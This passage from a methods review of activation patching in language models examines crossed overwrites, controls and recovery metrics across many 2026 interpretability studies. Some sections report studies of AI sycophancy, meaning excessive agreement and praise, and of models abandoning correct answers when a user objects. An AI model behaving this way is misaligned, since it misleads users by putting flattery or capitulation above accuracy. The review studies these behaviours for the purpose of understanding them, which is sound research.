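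A conflict prompt tells the model that in this game "small" means "big", and asks for a synonym of "small". The target is "big" and the distractor is "tiny", which fits the ordinary meaning of "small". A neutral prompt replaces "small" with a word with only weak associations, but keeps the target and distractor. The conflict reduces the target's lead over the distractor.

Wang copied states from the neutral run into the conflict run at three positions: the word being defined, the target word in the definition, and the defined word where it appears again in the question. In five models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, this restored 92% to 106% of the lost lead. Wang then replaced only the state at the target word in the definition with one from another item. The lead shrank in all 142 item-model combinations, and its average fell below that in the conflict run.

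The next table shows the change in each logit for two of the models. In the last condition, all three states come from another item.

| Model | States written in | Target | Distractor | Target's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | all from the same item | +0.17 | −3.72 | +3.89 |
| Gemma-2-2B | target-word state from another item | −8.04 | −6.02 | −2.03 |
| Gemma-2-2B | all from another item | −7.95 | −5.81 | −2.14 |
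| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | all from the same item | −6.97 | −11.05 | +4.08 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | target-word state from another item | −16.48 | −13.70 | −2.77 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | all from another item | −16.26 | −13.34 | −2.91 |

The distractor's score falls with the matched overwrite, but it falls even further with mismatched donors. Its fall is therefore not specific to the right content, and does not show that the matched overwrite works by suppressing the familiar meaning. The target, however, keeps much more of its score with the matched overwrite than with mismatched donors.

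Replacing a state with one from another item is a limited control because, as Wang points out, the donor item usually has a different target word. The target's score may fall only because the state no longer comes from the word "big", not because the model has lost the link between "big" and "small". A donor with the same target but a different defined word would help distinguish these two explanations.

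Raw logits also have no fixed zero, since adding the same number to every word's logit leaves all probabilities unchanged. Part of the large drops in logits with mismatched donors could therefore be a uniform shift across the vocabulary. Measuring log-probabilities would settle whether it is. Such a shift would not affect the target's lead over other words.

### An attention head that looks like an addition switch

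Content and answer are easier to separate in arithmetic than in grammatical number, where a singular donor nearly always favours "is" as well. If the recipient is "8 minus 2", the donor is "8 plus 2", and the overwritten state carries the operation, the recipient's answer should move from 6 towards 10. A donor of "5 times 2" also leads to 10 but involves no addition, so if 10 gains just as much, the state probably carries the answer. A donor of "9 minus 3" uses the same operation as the recipient. If its answer gains just as much as an addition donor's answer does, the overwrite is probably transferring the donor's context in general.

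Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, used such controls to test what attention heads do in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Quirke distinguishes four findings about a head:

- ablating it damages the task;
- a probe can read information about the task from its activation;
- restoring its activation after ablation repairs the same prompt;
- moving its activation into another prompt makes the model perform the donor's computation.

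Time arithmetic in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct met the first three. The prompts ask what time it is some hours before or after a given time. Ablating a set of five heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 nats, cutting its probability to about 15% of its former value. The largest loss on any other kind of task was 0.486 nats. A probe could read information about the task from the heads. Restoring the most important head's activations in the prompt repaired 82% of the damage from ablating it, while restoring them in the answer repaired only 6%.

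Quirke then moved this head's activations from an addition prompt into a matching subtraction prompt. The log-probability of the addition prompt's answer rose by 1.209, making it more than three times as probable. On its own, this result suggests that the head signals addition to the rest of the model.

With a same-computation donor, the rise was 1.338. The model also chose the correct answer 50% of the time instead of 62.5%. Answers that fitted the donor's operation and answers that made no sense rose together. The head therefore seems to carry broad information about the donor prompt rather than an instruction to add.

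This is less surprising given that the head sits in the model's first layer, where attention can read only the tokens' starting vectors. The head could pass on the word "after", but it can't use anything that later layers compute about the problem. Quirke calls the case favourable for transfer because the head met the other three criteria, but a head in the middle of the model might have been a fairer candidate for a switch between operations.

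Quirke reports transfer tests for eight heads or sets of heads whose activations in the prompt repaired most of the damage. None transferred a computation cleanly. In three, including the Qwen head, the scores rose, but they rose as much in the controls. In the other five, the likelihood of the donor's answer barely changed or fell, with changes between −0.21 and +0.001, so the controls were decisive only for the first three.

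Another Qwen head, outside this group, shows why a same-answer control is useful. Quirke found a set of directions in it that carry information about comparisons, such as whether the question asks for the largest or the smallest number. Strengthening this signal downstream raised the donor's answer by 0.222, but donors with the same answer and a different computation could raise it by a similar amount. On ten questions where the model had been nearly undecided, the intervention never changed the answer.

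### What makes a null result informative

The five cases with little or no effect could mean that the heads carry no transferable computation, or that the method would miss one if it were there. To tell these apart, a researcher needs a positive control, a case where the effect should appear if the method works.

Quirke's first positive control was a function vector, a direction for a task computed by averaging over prompts that contain worked examples. Adding it to Qwen on prompts that left the task open raised the success rate from 26.7% to 80%. But when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite task, the success rate was 0% with or without the vector. The interventions in the head tests also had to override an explicit request, so this control doesn't show that the method could have detected success in those tests.

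For that harder case, Quirke trained a small transformer three times on single-digit addition and subtraction. In one run, the model developed a compact state for the requested operation, and the intervention raised the rate of the other operation's answer from 4% to 94%. The strongest random control reached 33%. The other two runs developed no such state, so the method could not be tested on them. The successful run shows that the method can work on a residual-stream state in a toy model, but not that it would detect an instruction carried by attention heads in Qwen.

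Quirke ran the full set of transfer controls in only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task, with 25 questions per task, and the head results lack a complete set of confidence intervals. The firmest negative finding is for Qwen on problems such as $(a + b) \times c$, where adding a direction for the other operation produced that operation's answer in none of 32 trials each way. This puts the true rate below 10.9% each way with 95% confidence, though in one of the two cases the direction hardly affected the output. Quirke concludes only that ablation damage, readable information and repair do not establish transfer, and leaves open whether other components carry a transferable state.

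A positive control can also be too easy. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, looked for a direction that separates cases where a model drops a correct answer after the user objects from cases where it keeps it. They found no usable direction in five models below 7 billion parameters. As a positive control, they looked for a direction that separates conversations with an objection from those without, and found one that did so perfectly in all eight of their models. They therefore describe the failures as measured absences. But an objection is plainly visible in the text, so the control shows that the procedure works but doesn't show that it could find a faint signal. A known signal that was similarly faint would have been a more informative control.

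Aamir and Bin Adil also ablated directions in three models. In Qwen2.5-7B, where the direction had separated the cases well, ablation reduced the rate of dropped answers by 4.8 percentage points (interval 1.2 to 8.3). As a negative control, they ablated a direction in Qwen2.5-1.5B that had failed their test. The rate fell by 2.1 points, with an interval from a fall of 5.9 to a rise of 2.1. They take this as a sign that ablation doesn't just disturb a model generically. However, the two intervals overlap widely, and the smaller model may respond differently to any ablation. A control direction in the 7B model would be a closer match.

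### A small case that survives its controls

In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, Davide and Collovà (2026) report an effect that none of their controls reproduced. They studied Minerva-7B, a model trained on equal amounts of Italian and English text plus some code, using questions such as how many inhabitants "London, capital of France" has. They selected 25 prompts on which the model answered without correcting the falsehood, although the true name was readable in its activations. They then ablated the direction for the false name at every position in layers 19 to 29 and reran the prompts.

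| Ablated direction | Answers corrected | Outputs changed |
|---|---|---|
| false name | 11 of 25 | 22 of 25 |
| random | 0 of 25 | 7 of 25 |
| unrelated word | 0 of 25 | 3 of 25 |
| true name | 0 of 25 | 12 of 25 |

The difference between 11 corrections and none for the random direction is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001). Annotators rated 5 of the other 14 answers as partly correct, 6 as neither better nor worse than before (even if the wording had changed) and 3 as worse, because the model stopped giving an informative answer. Ablating a direction from a probe that told true premises from false ones with 77% accuracy also corrected no answers.

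Two people judged the answers for the false name and the random direction without knowing which was which. They agreed on whether the answer was now correct for 84% of the false-name answers. For the other two controls, Davide and Collovà only searched the text for the right name. They treat zero matches as an upper bound on corrections, but such a search can miss a correct answer that is worded differently.

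They argue that ablating the true name disturbed the output about as much as ablating the false one, so a larger disturbance can't explain the corrections. But the counts, 12 and 22, are not very close. The directions had equal length, but the edits may still have differed in size, as in Eftekharizadeh's study. The false name had just appeared in the prompt, so the states probably had a larger component along its direction than along an unrelated word's direction.

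Davide and Collovà also checked that the ablation removes the intended word. On 116 prompts that the model answered correctly, ablating the direction for the true name removed that name from 99 answers, while ablating a random direction removed it from 3. The rest of the sentence usually stayed intact, as when the model wrote that an Italian artist had painted the Mona Lisa without naming him. This suggests that the 11 corrections may have occurred simply because the intervention prevented the model from saying the false name, and the true name was the next best candidate. The effect would still be specific to the false name, but it would not show that the false name's direction normally suppresses the true one. The evidence is also narrow, since 18 of the 25 prompts assumed the falsehood while asking about something else.

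## What does a crossed overwrite show that a one-way overwrite cannot?

Controls such as shuffled donors vary what a researcher writes into a run, but often not the direction of the overwrite. If a researcher only writes singular states into plural runs, a model that answers "is" whenever it is disturbed will seem to follow every donor. Writing plural states into singular runs would reveal this, because the same model would still answer "is".

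A crossed overwrite writes states in both directions between two conditions, so that each kind of recipient meets each kind of donor:

| Recipient | Plural donor, "The dogs by the river" | Singular donor, "The dog by the river" |
|---|---|---|
| The keys near the cabinet | $D_{PP}$ | $D_{PS}$ |
| The key near the cabinet | $D_{SP}$ | $D_{SS}$ |

$D$ is still the logit difference between "are" and "is". The first subscript letter gives the recipient's grammatical number and the second gives the donor's, so $D_{PS}$ is the difference after writing a singular state into a plural run. Every donor state comes from a different phrase than the recipient's, even when the numbers match.

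*Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) calls this design "bidirectional interventions", and *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) calls it "bidirectional activation patching". Both papers fill only the two cells in which donor and recipient differ. Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, crosses two models instead of two texts and calls this cross-patching.

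### What each explanation predicts

Suppose, with new invented numbers, that the logit difference is +4 in ordinary plural runs and −4 in ordinary singular runs. The explanations for a changed output then make different predictions for the two mixed cells:

| Explanation | Singular state in the "keys" run | Plural state in the "key" run |
|---|---|---|
| The state carries most of the effect | −3 | +3 |
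| The overwrite destroys all information about number | 0 | 0 |
| The overwrite does damage, and the damaged model favours "is" | −2 | −2 |

In the first row, the untouched state at the subject again keeps the scores from reaching −4 and +4. In the last row, the overwrite fails in one direction, because a plural donor leaves "is" in the lead. A researcher who ran only the other direction, with the "keys" recipient, would see the score fall by 6 and "is" overtake "are", and could mistake this for success.

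*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports an asymmetry of this kind in a real model. The effects of overwriting several feed-forward layers depended on the direction, and the largest effects, in layers 33 and 35, involved the model's prediction of the answer "short". The asymmetry need not be damage, but a researcher who tested only one direction could have found a large or a small effect, depending on which they chose.

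In the BERT study, researchers copied selected neurons from AI-written texts into human-written ones to test whether the neurons are sufficient for a probe's verdict of "AI". They also copied them the other way to test whether they are partly necessary for that verdict. But if damage makes the probe more likely to answer "human", the second test will succeed whatever information the neurons carry. The researchers partly controlled for this by running both tests with randomly chosen neurons as well.

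Crossing leaves one result in the table ambiguous. Scores of 0 and 0 could mean either that the overwrite destroys all information about number or that the state carries exactly half of the effect. In the second case, each overwrite would move the score halfway across the natural gap of 8, from +4 down to 0 or from −4 up to 0.

### Donors that agree with the recipient

The two remaining cells distinguish between these explanations. If the state carries half of the effect, overwriting it in the "keys" run with a plural state from "The dogs by the river" should leave the score at +4, because the grammatical number stays the same. If a state from any other sentence destroys the information, the score should fall to 0 here too.

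All four cells together give the donor effect, which is the average change in the score when the donor switches from singular to plural:

$$E_{\text{donor}} = \tfrac12\big[(D_{PP} - D_{PS}) + (D_{SP} - D_{SS})\big]$$

| Explanation | $D_{PP}$ | $D_{PS}$ | $D_{SP}$ | $D_{SS}$ | Donor effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State carries most of the effect | +4 | −3 | +3 | −4 | 7 |
| State carries half of the effect | +4 | 0 | 0 | −4 | 4 |
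| Any foreign state destroys number | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Any foreign state makes the model favour "is" | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 | 0 |

Each pair of round brackets compares two overwrites of the same recipient. A disturbance that comes from the recipient, or from inserting any foreign state, has the same size in both terms and cancels. Only a disturbance that depends on the donor's number can remain.

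The model might work normally with a foreign state whose number matches the rest of the run and fail only when the two numbers conflict. The four scores would then be +4, 0, 0 and −4, the same as for a state that carries half of the effect. If the conflict pushed the model toward "is", the mixed cells would both be −2, and the two differences in the formula would be 6 and 2 rather than equal. Unequal differences suggest damage but don't prove it, because, as Vaidyanathan and colleagues showed, the effect of an overwrite also includes interactions with the recipient's other states.

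Some studies have used donors that agree with the recipient in this way. *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) examines a transformer that computes an answer from three inputs, N, B and D. The researchers overwrote the vectors that the output positions read through attention from one position in D. The model switched to the donor's answer only when the donor differed in D, not when it differed in N or B. Overwriting these vectors in the first layer alone produced the donor's exact answer in 81%, 79% and 43% of cases in three separately trained models.

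*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) includes a donor that follows the same rule as the matched donor but uses entirely different tokens. If this donor restores the right answer, the overwritten attention heads must carry something that doesn't depend on the particular tokens. But the paper attributes the effect to the heads only if the matched donor does better than this one. A head that carried only the abstract rule would fail that requirement, because both donors should then work equally well.

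### Two digits from two numbers

A clash is much easier to recognise when the variable has more than two values. A damaged model might default to "is", which is also the singular donor's answer, but when the answer is one of ten digits, damage alone wouldn't favour the donor's digit.

In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) crossed two parts of a single state. They gave addition and subtraction problems with answers from 0 to 99 to Gemma4-12B-it, a model that accepts text and images. The model writes two-digit answers one digit at a time, starting with the tens. Using distributed alignment search (DAS), they found 22 dimensions of the residual stream after layer 43 of 48, just before the answer. Swapping the values in these dimensions usually replaces the whole answer.

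They then split these 22 dimensions into two parts. The readout part has 9 dimensions and contains everything in the 22 that the output layer can use directly to choose between digits. The latent part has the other 13, which have no direct effect on that choice.

Suppose the recipient's answer is 31. Juan and colleagues replace its readout part with the one from a run whose answer is 52, and its latent part with the one from a run whose answer is 67. If the readout part sets the tens digit and the latent part sets the units digit, the model should write 57, which is not the answer in any of the three runs. The next table uses these numbers as labels, but its percentages cover all pairs in which both digits differ.

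| Written into the "31" run | Writes 52 | Writes 57 | Writes 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both parts from 52 | 74.5% | 1.7% | 7.8% |
| Readout part from 52, latent part from 67 | 4.7% | 51.6% | 11.8% |
| Readout part from 52 only | 10.4% | 7.5% | 17.4% |
| Latent part only | 4.4% | 1.2% | 75.9% |

In the crossed condition, the tens digit followed the readout part in 83.9% of trials, close to the 88.3% when both parts came from the same number. The units digit followed the latent part in 57.7% of trials, compared with 77.9% when both parts came from the same number and 8.7% when only the readout part was written in. Damage can't explain this pattern, because each part changed a different digit to match the number it came from.

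One of the controls supports the original claim, even though it produced hybrids almost as often as before. When the latent part came from an unrelated number, the model still wrote a hybrid in 49.1% of cases, but this hybrid had the *unrelated* number's units digit, so the output followed the value that the control had supplied.

The result is weaker for the units digit. Part of the loss may come from mixing two numbers, since the latent part seems to encode the whole number and so conflicts with the readout part on the tens digit too. In a separate test, the two donors shared their tens digit, as 52 and 57 do. The crossed state then produced the latent donor's full answer in 69.2% of cases, compared with 79.9% when both parts came from one number, which is a smaller relative loss.

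Juan and colleagues also measured the overwrite's effect at the next step, where the model writes the units digit. At layer 44, the change in the readout directions hardly resembled the natural difference between the two numbers (cosine 0.11). The resemblance was much closer at layer 45 (0.72), where attention can first read states that the overwrite has altered, and the median cosine was 0.85 by the last layer. This is some evidence that the later layers process the written-in number much as they process a natural one, which the digit counts alone would not show. Juan and colleagues found the same delayed influence in a second model, Ministral-3-14B, although the dimensions they learned there controlled the complete answer in only 30% to 40% of cases.

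### A score that damage can also reach

Many experiments have only two outcomes and no donors that agree with the recipient. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (Shih, Winnicki and Cao, 2026) studies what a model does when a prompt contradicts a fact it has learned. A high-authority prompt states that the grass is definitely purple, and a low-authority prompt mentions an unverified rumour that it is. Models answer "purple" more often after the high-authority prompt.

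Shih and colleagues took the average difference between high- and low-authority states as a direction. They computed it from prompts where the claim was true, so that it would not simply reflect a choice between two answers. They then exchanged the positions of matched prompts along this direction, in both directions and at eight layers. Let $p_H$ and $p_L$ be the shares of high- and low-authority prompts on which the unaltered model follows the context, and $p_{L \leftarrow H}$ the share for low-authority prompts that received the high-authority value. The mediation score averages the two shifts and divides by the natural gap:

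$$M = \frac{(p_{L \leftarrow H} - p_L) + (p_H - p_{H \leftarrow L})}{2\,(p_H - p_L)}$$

A complete exchange gives 1 and no effect gives 0. Rearranging the terms shows what damage would give:

$$M = \frac12 + \frac{p_{L \leftarrow H} - p_{H \leftarrow L}}{2\,(p_H - p_L)}$$

If damage makes both kinds of recipient behave alike, the second term is zero and $M$ is exactly ½, whatever that behaviour is. In the running example, results of 0 and 0 give ½, and so do results of −2 and −2. But a score above ½ means that low-authority prompts now follow the context more often than high-authority ones.

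Exchanging values along the single authority direction closed 68% of the gap in a Qwen model, 56% in a Llama model and 30% in an OLMo model. These figures add the two shifts, so a complete exchange would count as 200%. The corresponding values of $M$ are only 0.34, 0.28 and 0.15, which partial damage could also produce. The controls are better evidence against damage, because exchanging values along random directions had almost no effect.

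Shih and colleagues then added up to three more directions, fitted to prompts in which context and memory conflict. On 24 held-out objects, $M$ rose from 0.326 with one direction to 0.691 with two, 0.755 with three and 0.836 with four. Damage that makes the recipients alike can't produce such scores. But the added directions failed a test of whether they were specific to authority. When Shih and colleagues scrambled the authority labels before fitting, two of the resulting directions did at least as well as the real pair in all 99 draws, and four did at least as well as the real four in 66 of 99.

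Scrambled labels can work here because the donors are still real high- and low-authority runs. Any direction along which these runs differ will carry some of that difference across. If the states already contain the model's leaning towards "purple" or "green", a direction for that leaning will move the answer both ways even though it doesn't encode authority. So the two-way result is good evidence that the added directions carry something that affects the choice, but not that they encode authority.

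Shih and colleagues also tested the direction separately from the values exchanged along it. On questions about what objects are made of, exchanging values along a direction learned from the colour questions closed only 8.5% of the gap, compared with 57.4% for a direction learned from the material questions. When they kept the material direction but took the values from colour prompts, they closed 68.4%, while a control that broke the link between values and authority closed 7.7%.

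Rescaling the colour values to fit the material task did not help, because it pushed both high- and low-authority prompts towards memory. Compared with unscaled values, the rescaled ones made high-authority prompts 10.6 percentage points less likely to follow the context, as intended. But they also made low-authority prompts 14.8 points less likely to follow it, when the exchange should have made them more likely to. If only high-authority prompts had been tested, the rescaling would have looked like an improvement.

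### When both directions improve

The same comparison helps interpret a more puzzling result from Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026). In *StateSwap*, they gave two models multiple-choice questions with a support prompt, which asks which option is correct, and an elimination prompt, which asks which options are incorrect. Both prompts end with an added token that has no trained meaning. For each question, they swapped the state at this token between the two prompts, across layers 11 to 20 in Qwen-2.5-7B and 21 to 40 in GLM-4-9B. The table gives the results before and after the swap. Overlap is the share of questions answered correctly with both prompts among those answered correctly with at least one.

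| Model and questions | Accuracy, support | Accuracy, elimination | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, general (MMLU) | 65.5 → 66.5 | 65.4 → 66.3 | 75.5 → 76.6 |
| Qwen, medical | 77.1 → 80.3 | 74.4 → 77.5 | 78.1 → 81.6 |
| GLM, general (MMLU) | 66.5 → 69.2 | 68.7 → 72.4 | 73.0 → 78.2 |
| GLM, medical | 75.9 → 76.8 | 73.5 → 77.9 | 78.7 → 82.5 |

All eight accuracies rose after the crossed overwrite. If the state carried whatever makes one prompt better than the other, the two prompts' accuracies should have swapped. For Qwen on medical questions, accuracy with the support prompt should have fallen from 77.1% towards 74.4%, and accuracy with the elimination prompt should have risen towards 77.1%. The state doesn't seem to carry the instruction to list wrong options either. If it did, the support runs would presumably have started listing them, and their accuracy would have dropped sharply.

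Another possibility is that the state carries information about the answer. The donor had processed the same question, so its state could bring in the result of a second attempt. The scoring may also contribute. Gao and colleagues ran each prompt in two wordings and counted a question as correct only if both runs were right, so an overwrite that made the runs agree more often could raise the score. Higher accuracy also tends to increase the overlap by itself.

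Gao and colleagues claim only that the activations are relevant to behaviour, and the changed predictions support this. One could test whether the prompt's framing matters by using a donor prompt with the same framing but different wording. If accuracy rose just as much, the benefit would come from processing the question a second time rather than from the contrast between support and elimination.

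### Crossing two models

Zhou's cross-patching fills the same kind of table by giving the same text to two models, a base model and a tuned version of it, trained further, for example, to follow instructions. Zhou divides both models at the same depth, in most pairs about 60% of the way through, and runs each model's later layers once on the states from its own earlier layers and once on the states from the other model's. The overwrite replaces the states at every position, so no information from the text can bypass it.

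Zhou measures the result at the first point where the two models would write different tokens. The score $Y$ is the logit of the tuned model's token minus the logit of the base model's. With the source of the earlier layers as the first letter and the source of the later layers as the second (T for tuned, B for base), the quantity of interest is

$$C = (Y_{TT} - Y_{TB}) - (Y_{BT} - Y_{BB})$$

$C$ is an interaction. The first difference is the effect of replacing the base model's later layers with the tuned ones on the tuned model's states, and the second is the same effect on the base model's states. If $C$ is near zero, the tuned later layers work about equally well on both sets of states. If it is positive, they work better on states from the earlier layers they were trained with.

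Across five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, the tuned later layers raised the score by 2.44 on their own model's states but by only 0.76 on the base model's, so $C$ averaged 1.68. These layers made the tuned model's token the top choice in 51.3% of cases on their own model's states and 22.3% on the base model's. By contrast, the later layers of OpenMath2, a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained for mathematics, raised the score on mathematical prompts by 3.28 on their own model's states and by 3.43 on the base model's. A researcher who replaced the later layers only within the tuned models would have seen a large effect in both cases and missed this difference.

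Zhou then looked for a cause by training pairs of models to give identical responses. One model in each pair received ordinary formatting instructions, and the other received invented codes such as "::DAX::". Learning the codes rather than ordinary instructions raised $C$ by 5.56 in Qwen3-4B and by 4.18 in Llama-3.1-8B, with an increase in all three repetitions for each. This is stronger evidence than the comparison of released models, which differ in many ways at once. However, it only shows a difference between two kinds of training, and $C$ itself remained negative in two of the three Llama models that learned the codes.

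Damage can contribute to $C$, because two of the four cells combine layers that never trained together. If both mixtures scored 0, $C$ would equal $Y_{TT} + Y_{BB}$. With invented scores of +5 for the tuned model and −3 for the base model, $C$ would be +2 because the tuned model prefers its own token more strongly than the base model prefers its own. Zhou found that writing a model's own states back in changed nothing and that correcting for a rotation between the two models' states barely altered $C$. These checks make faulty code and mismatched axes unlikely, but, as Zhou acknowledges, they don't make the mixtures natural. The OpenMath2 result shows, however, that mixing layers isn't always disruptive.

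*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) deals with the disruption more directly in an exploratory test on arithmetic problems. Its researchers move states from one checkpoint to another in two ways. One state comes from a matched problem with the opposite incoming carry, and the other from the recipient's own problem. They then subtract:

$$\Delta_{\text{carry}} = m(h_{\text{opposite carry}}) - m(h_{\text{same input}})$$

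Here $m$ is the receiving model's preference for the digit that the opposite carry would give. Both transfers are between the same two checkpoints, so the disruption they share cancels, as the shared effect of a foreign state does in the donor effect.

### When neither direction has an effect

A crossed overwrite can also change nothing in either direction. Jin, Yang and Wang (2026), in *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, studied models that reason without writing out their steps, feeding their last internal state back in as the next input instead of producing a word. The models had to work out which of two categories something belongs to from a list of statements such as "Every *u* is a *v*". In each of 405 questions, Jin and colleagues changed one statement so that the other category became correct.

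They transferred the reasoning states between the original and edited versions of each question, in both directions and at three points in the training of a GPT-2 model. In one test they replaced the first two states, and in another they replaced all of them. Each test changed only 2 of 2,430 answers.

Jin and colleagues leave open whether the states contain reasoning, because the recipient still had its own question and could recover the information through other computation. The states might hold the correct intermediate steps but have no influence, or the model might use them only when it can't get the answer from the text.

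The transfer also had fewer than 2,430 chances to change an answer. At the last of the three checkpoints, the model gave the same answer to both versions of 335 of the 405 questions, so even a perfect transfer would not have changed those answers. At the first checkpoint, the model answered both versions of 220 questions correctly, so the transfer had many chances to change an answer there.

Noise had a larger effect at that first checkpoint, where replacing all the reasoning states with random vectors of the same length changed 6.5% of answers to the original test questions. Some of this was probably damage. But noise also removes anything the states hold about the rest of the question, which a transfer preserves because the original and edited versions differ in only one statement. The two-way null result therefore applies only to what differs between donor and recipient.

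An overwrite may also cover too few positions. *Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026) tested prompts that define a task by worked examples. Overwriting one position did not transfer the donor's task at any of the model's 28 layers, even though a probe could identify the task perfectly. Overwriting the outputs of all the examples together transferred it in up to 96% of cases at layer 8, but almost never by layer 16. This wider overwrite reached a 50% transfer rate for only 7 of 56 task pairs. Overwriting in both directions or adding a second donor would not have fixed the single-position experiment.

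### What can still follow the donor both ways

An overwrite that succeeds both ways may still act through a hidden pathway, because that pathway may also work both ways. In the three-neuron network of Makelov and colleagues, the diagonal overwrite lowered the "keys" run from +3 to −2 through a neuron that is normally silent. The other way, the state becomes (0.5, 2.5, −2) and the output is 2 × 2.5 − 2 = +3, the same as the plural donor's score. A donor with the same grammatical number as the recipient changes nothing. The misleading direction therefore has a donor effect of 5, equal to the whole natural difference.

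A state that already contains the donor's answer, such as a preference for "is", will also pass the test. In *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, He and Wu (2026) distinguish transferring an answer from transferring a variable by using cases with three possible answers. They studied small networks whose parts exchange messages, where one part has information about who holds each object and another has information about where each person is.

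In one of He and Wu's examples, the football belongs to Jeff in the recipient run. Jeff is in the room and Bill is in the hospital. In the donor run, the football belongs to Bill, who is in the kitchen. He and Wu write the donor's message into the recipient run and ask where the football is. If the second part doesn't use the message, the answer is "room". If the message contains the donor's finished answer, it is "kitchen". If the message contains only the fact that Bill has the football, and the second part looks up Bill's location in the recipient run, the answer is "hospital".

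He and Wu first checked the method on four networks they had built to work in one way or the other, and it identified the right way in all 4,096 cases. In their four main models, which learned how to use the messages during training, 97% of overwrites gave the third answer. They also found two models that differ only in their training data, one of which passes on a finished answer while the other looks it up. Accuracy, ablation and an ordinary overwrite had given the same result for both.

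A crossed version of the running example uses the recipient "Yesterday the keys near the cabinet", which calls for "were", and the donor "Today the key near the cabinet", which calls for "is". If the state copied from the donor carries only the subject's number, the model should combine it with the recipient's "Yesterday" and write "was". If the model writes "is", the copied state carries either the finished answer or the donor's tense.

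An overwrite can also copy context along with the variable in less obvious ways. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) cautions that replacing a whole residual-stream state may transfer its meaning, how far the computation has progressed and other contextual information together. Varying the donor's topic averages out some of this context, but not anything that changes whenever the variable does.

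*Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) used multiple-choice questions to measure the problem, changing how the options were labelled. When donor and recipient both used the original letters, copying the full state made the model choose the donor's option in 75.3% of 150 pairs. When the recipient's options had digits instead, the rate fell to 7.3%, well below the model's rate of 32.0% without an overwrite. In 44.0% of these pairs, the model wrote the donor's letter, which was not among the recipient's options. When both used letters, swaps in either direction could have seemed to transfer a choice, although much of what the state carried was the letter itself.

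## How much of a behaviour passes through the altered state?

Swapping a state between two runs can shift each run's behaviour towards the other's and still account for only part of the difference between them. Researchers usually express that part as a percentage, but the same component can score 0% or 100% depending on which run they start from.

### Restoring and corrupting

Researchers call the run that shows the behaviour they want to explain the clean run. The other, the corrupted run, uses a text that lacks whatever produces that behaviour. For example, the clean text could be "The keys near the cabinet" and the corrupted text "The key near the cabinet". To restore a state, researchers write its clean value into the corrupted run and measure how much of the behaviour returns. To corrupt a state, they write its corrupted value into the clean run and measure how much of the behaviour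 disappears.

Suppose components A and B both output 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. One model shows the behaviour only if both components output 1, and another shows it if at least one does.

| Run | A | B | AND model | OR model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| clean | 1 | 1 | yes | yes |
| corrupted | 0 | 0 | no | no |
| corrupted, with A restored | 1 | 0 | no | yes |
| clean, with A corrupted | 0 | 1 | no | yes |

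In the AND model, restoring A recovers nothing because B is still missing, while corrupting A removes everything. In the OR model, restoring A recovers everything, while corrupting A removes nothing because B is enough. Restoring therefore tests whether A is sufficient when the rest of the model is corrupted, and corrupting tests whether A is necessary when the rest is intact. Vaidyanathan and colleagues credit the AND and OR reading to Heimersheim and Nanda, and note that corrupting is currently the default way to measure a component's importance.

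The results of the two tests can differ almost as much in a real model. In *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026) studied sycophancy (excessive agreement and praise) in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They instructed the model to be sycophantic in the clean run and not to be in the corrupted run. They then selected 9,776 edges, which are connections from one component's output to another's input. Corrupting only these edges removed 101.1% of the difference in the model's preference for a sycophantic answer, but restoring only these edges recovered 16.9%. With 99,979 edges, corrupting removed 100.2% and restoring recovered 76.8%. With only the corrupting test, a researcher would have had no reason to look beyond the smaller set.

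### Turning the result into a percentage

The usual measure for restoring is normalised recovery:

$$R = \frac{D_{\text{restored}} - D_{\text{corrupted}}}{D_{\text{clean}} - D_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

If the logit difference is +3 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and +2 after restoring the state at "cabinet", then $R$ = 4/5, or 80%. When the intervention corrupts a state instead of restoring it, the numerator is the drop in logit difference from the clean run.

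This ratio becomes unstable when its denominator, the natural gap, is small. Suppose an overwrite shifts the logit difference by 1 on each of ten pairs of texts. The natural gap is 5 for nine pairs and 0.1 for the tenth, so the recoveries are 20% nine times and 1,000% once, which average 118%. Dividing the total shift by the total gap instead gives 22%. Researchers can also leave out pairs whose natural gap is below a threshold, provided they set the threshold in advance.

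A value above 100% can't be a share of the behaviour. It may arise because the components left corrupted normally push against the behaviour, as Ahmad and colleagues' counterweights do, or because the overwrite pushed the state too far. Some researchers clip the results, setting values above 100% to 100% and values below 0% to 0%. This hides the overshoot and can make noise look like an effect. If a useless site gives +30% on half of the prompts and −30% on the other half, its average recovery is 0%, but after clipping it is 15%. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu leave their values unclipped.

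A logit difference compares only two answers, so recovery can also look perfect after an overwrite has wrecked the output. *Test, then Route* (2026), which studies how models follow if-then rules in a prompt, therefore counts an overwrite as changing the answer only if the two candidate answers together keep at least 30% of the probability. More generally, Zhang and Nanda (2024) found in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* that changing the measure or the method of corruption could lead to very different conclusions about which components are important.

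### The best of many sites

Researchers often try every layer and report the highest recovery. If 100 sites have no real effect and their measured recoveries vary randomly with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the highest will typically be about 25%. The maximum can mislead even without noise, because it doesn't show how much the sites differ. *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate* (2026) reports recoveries of 82.1% at the best layer and 26.2% at the worst for Qwen2.5-14B on maths questions with typing errors.

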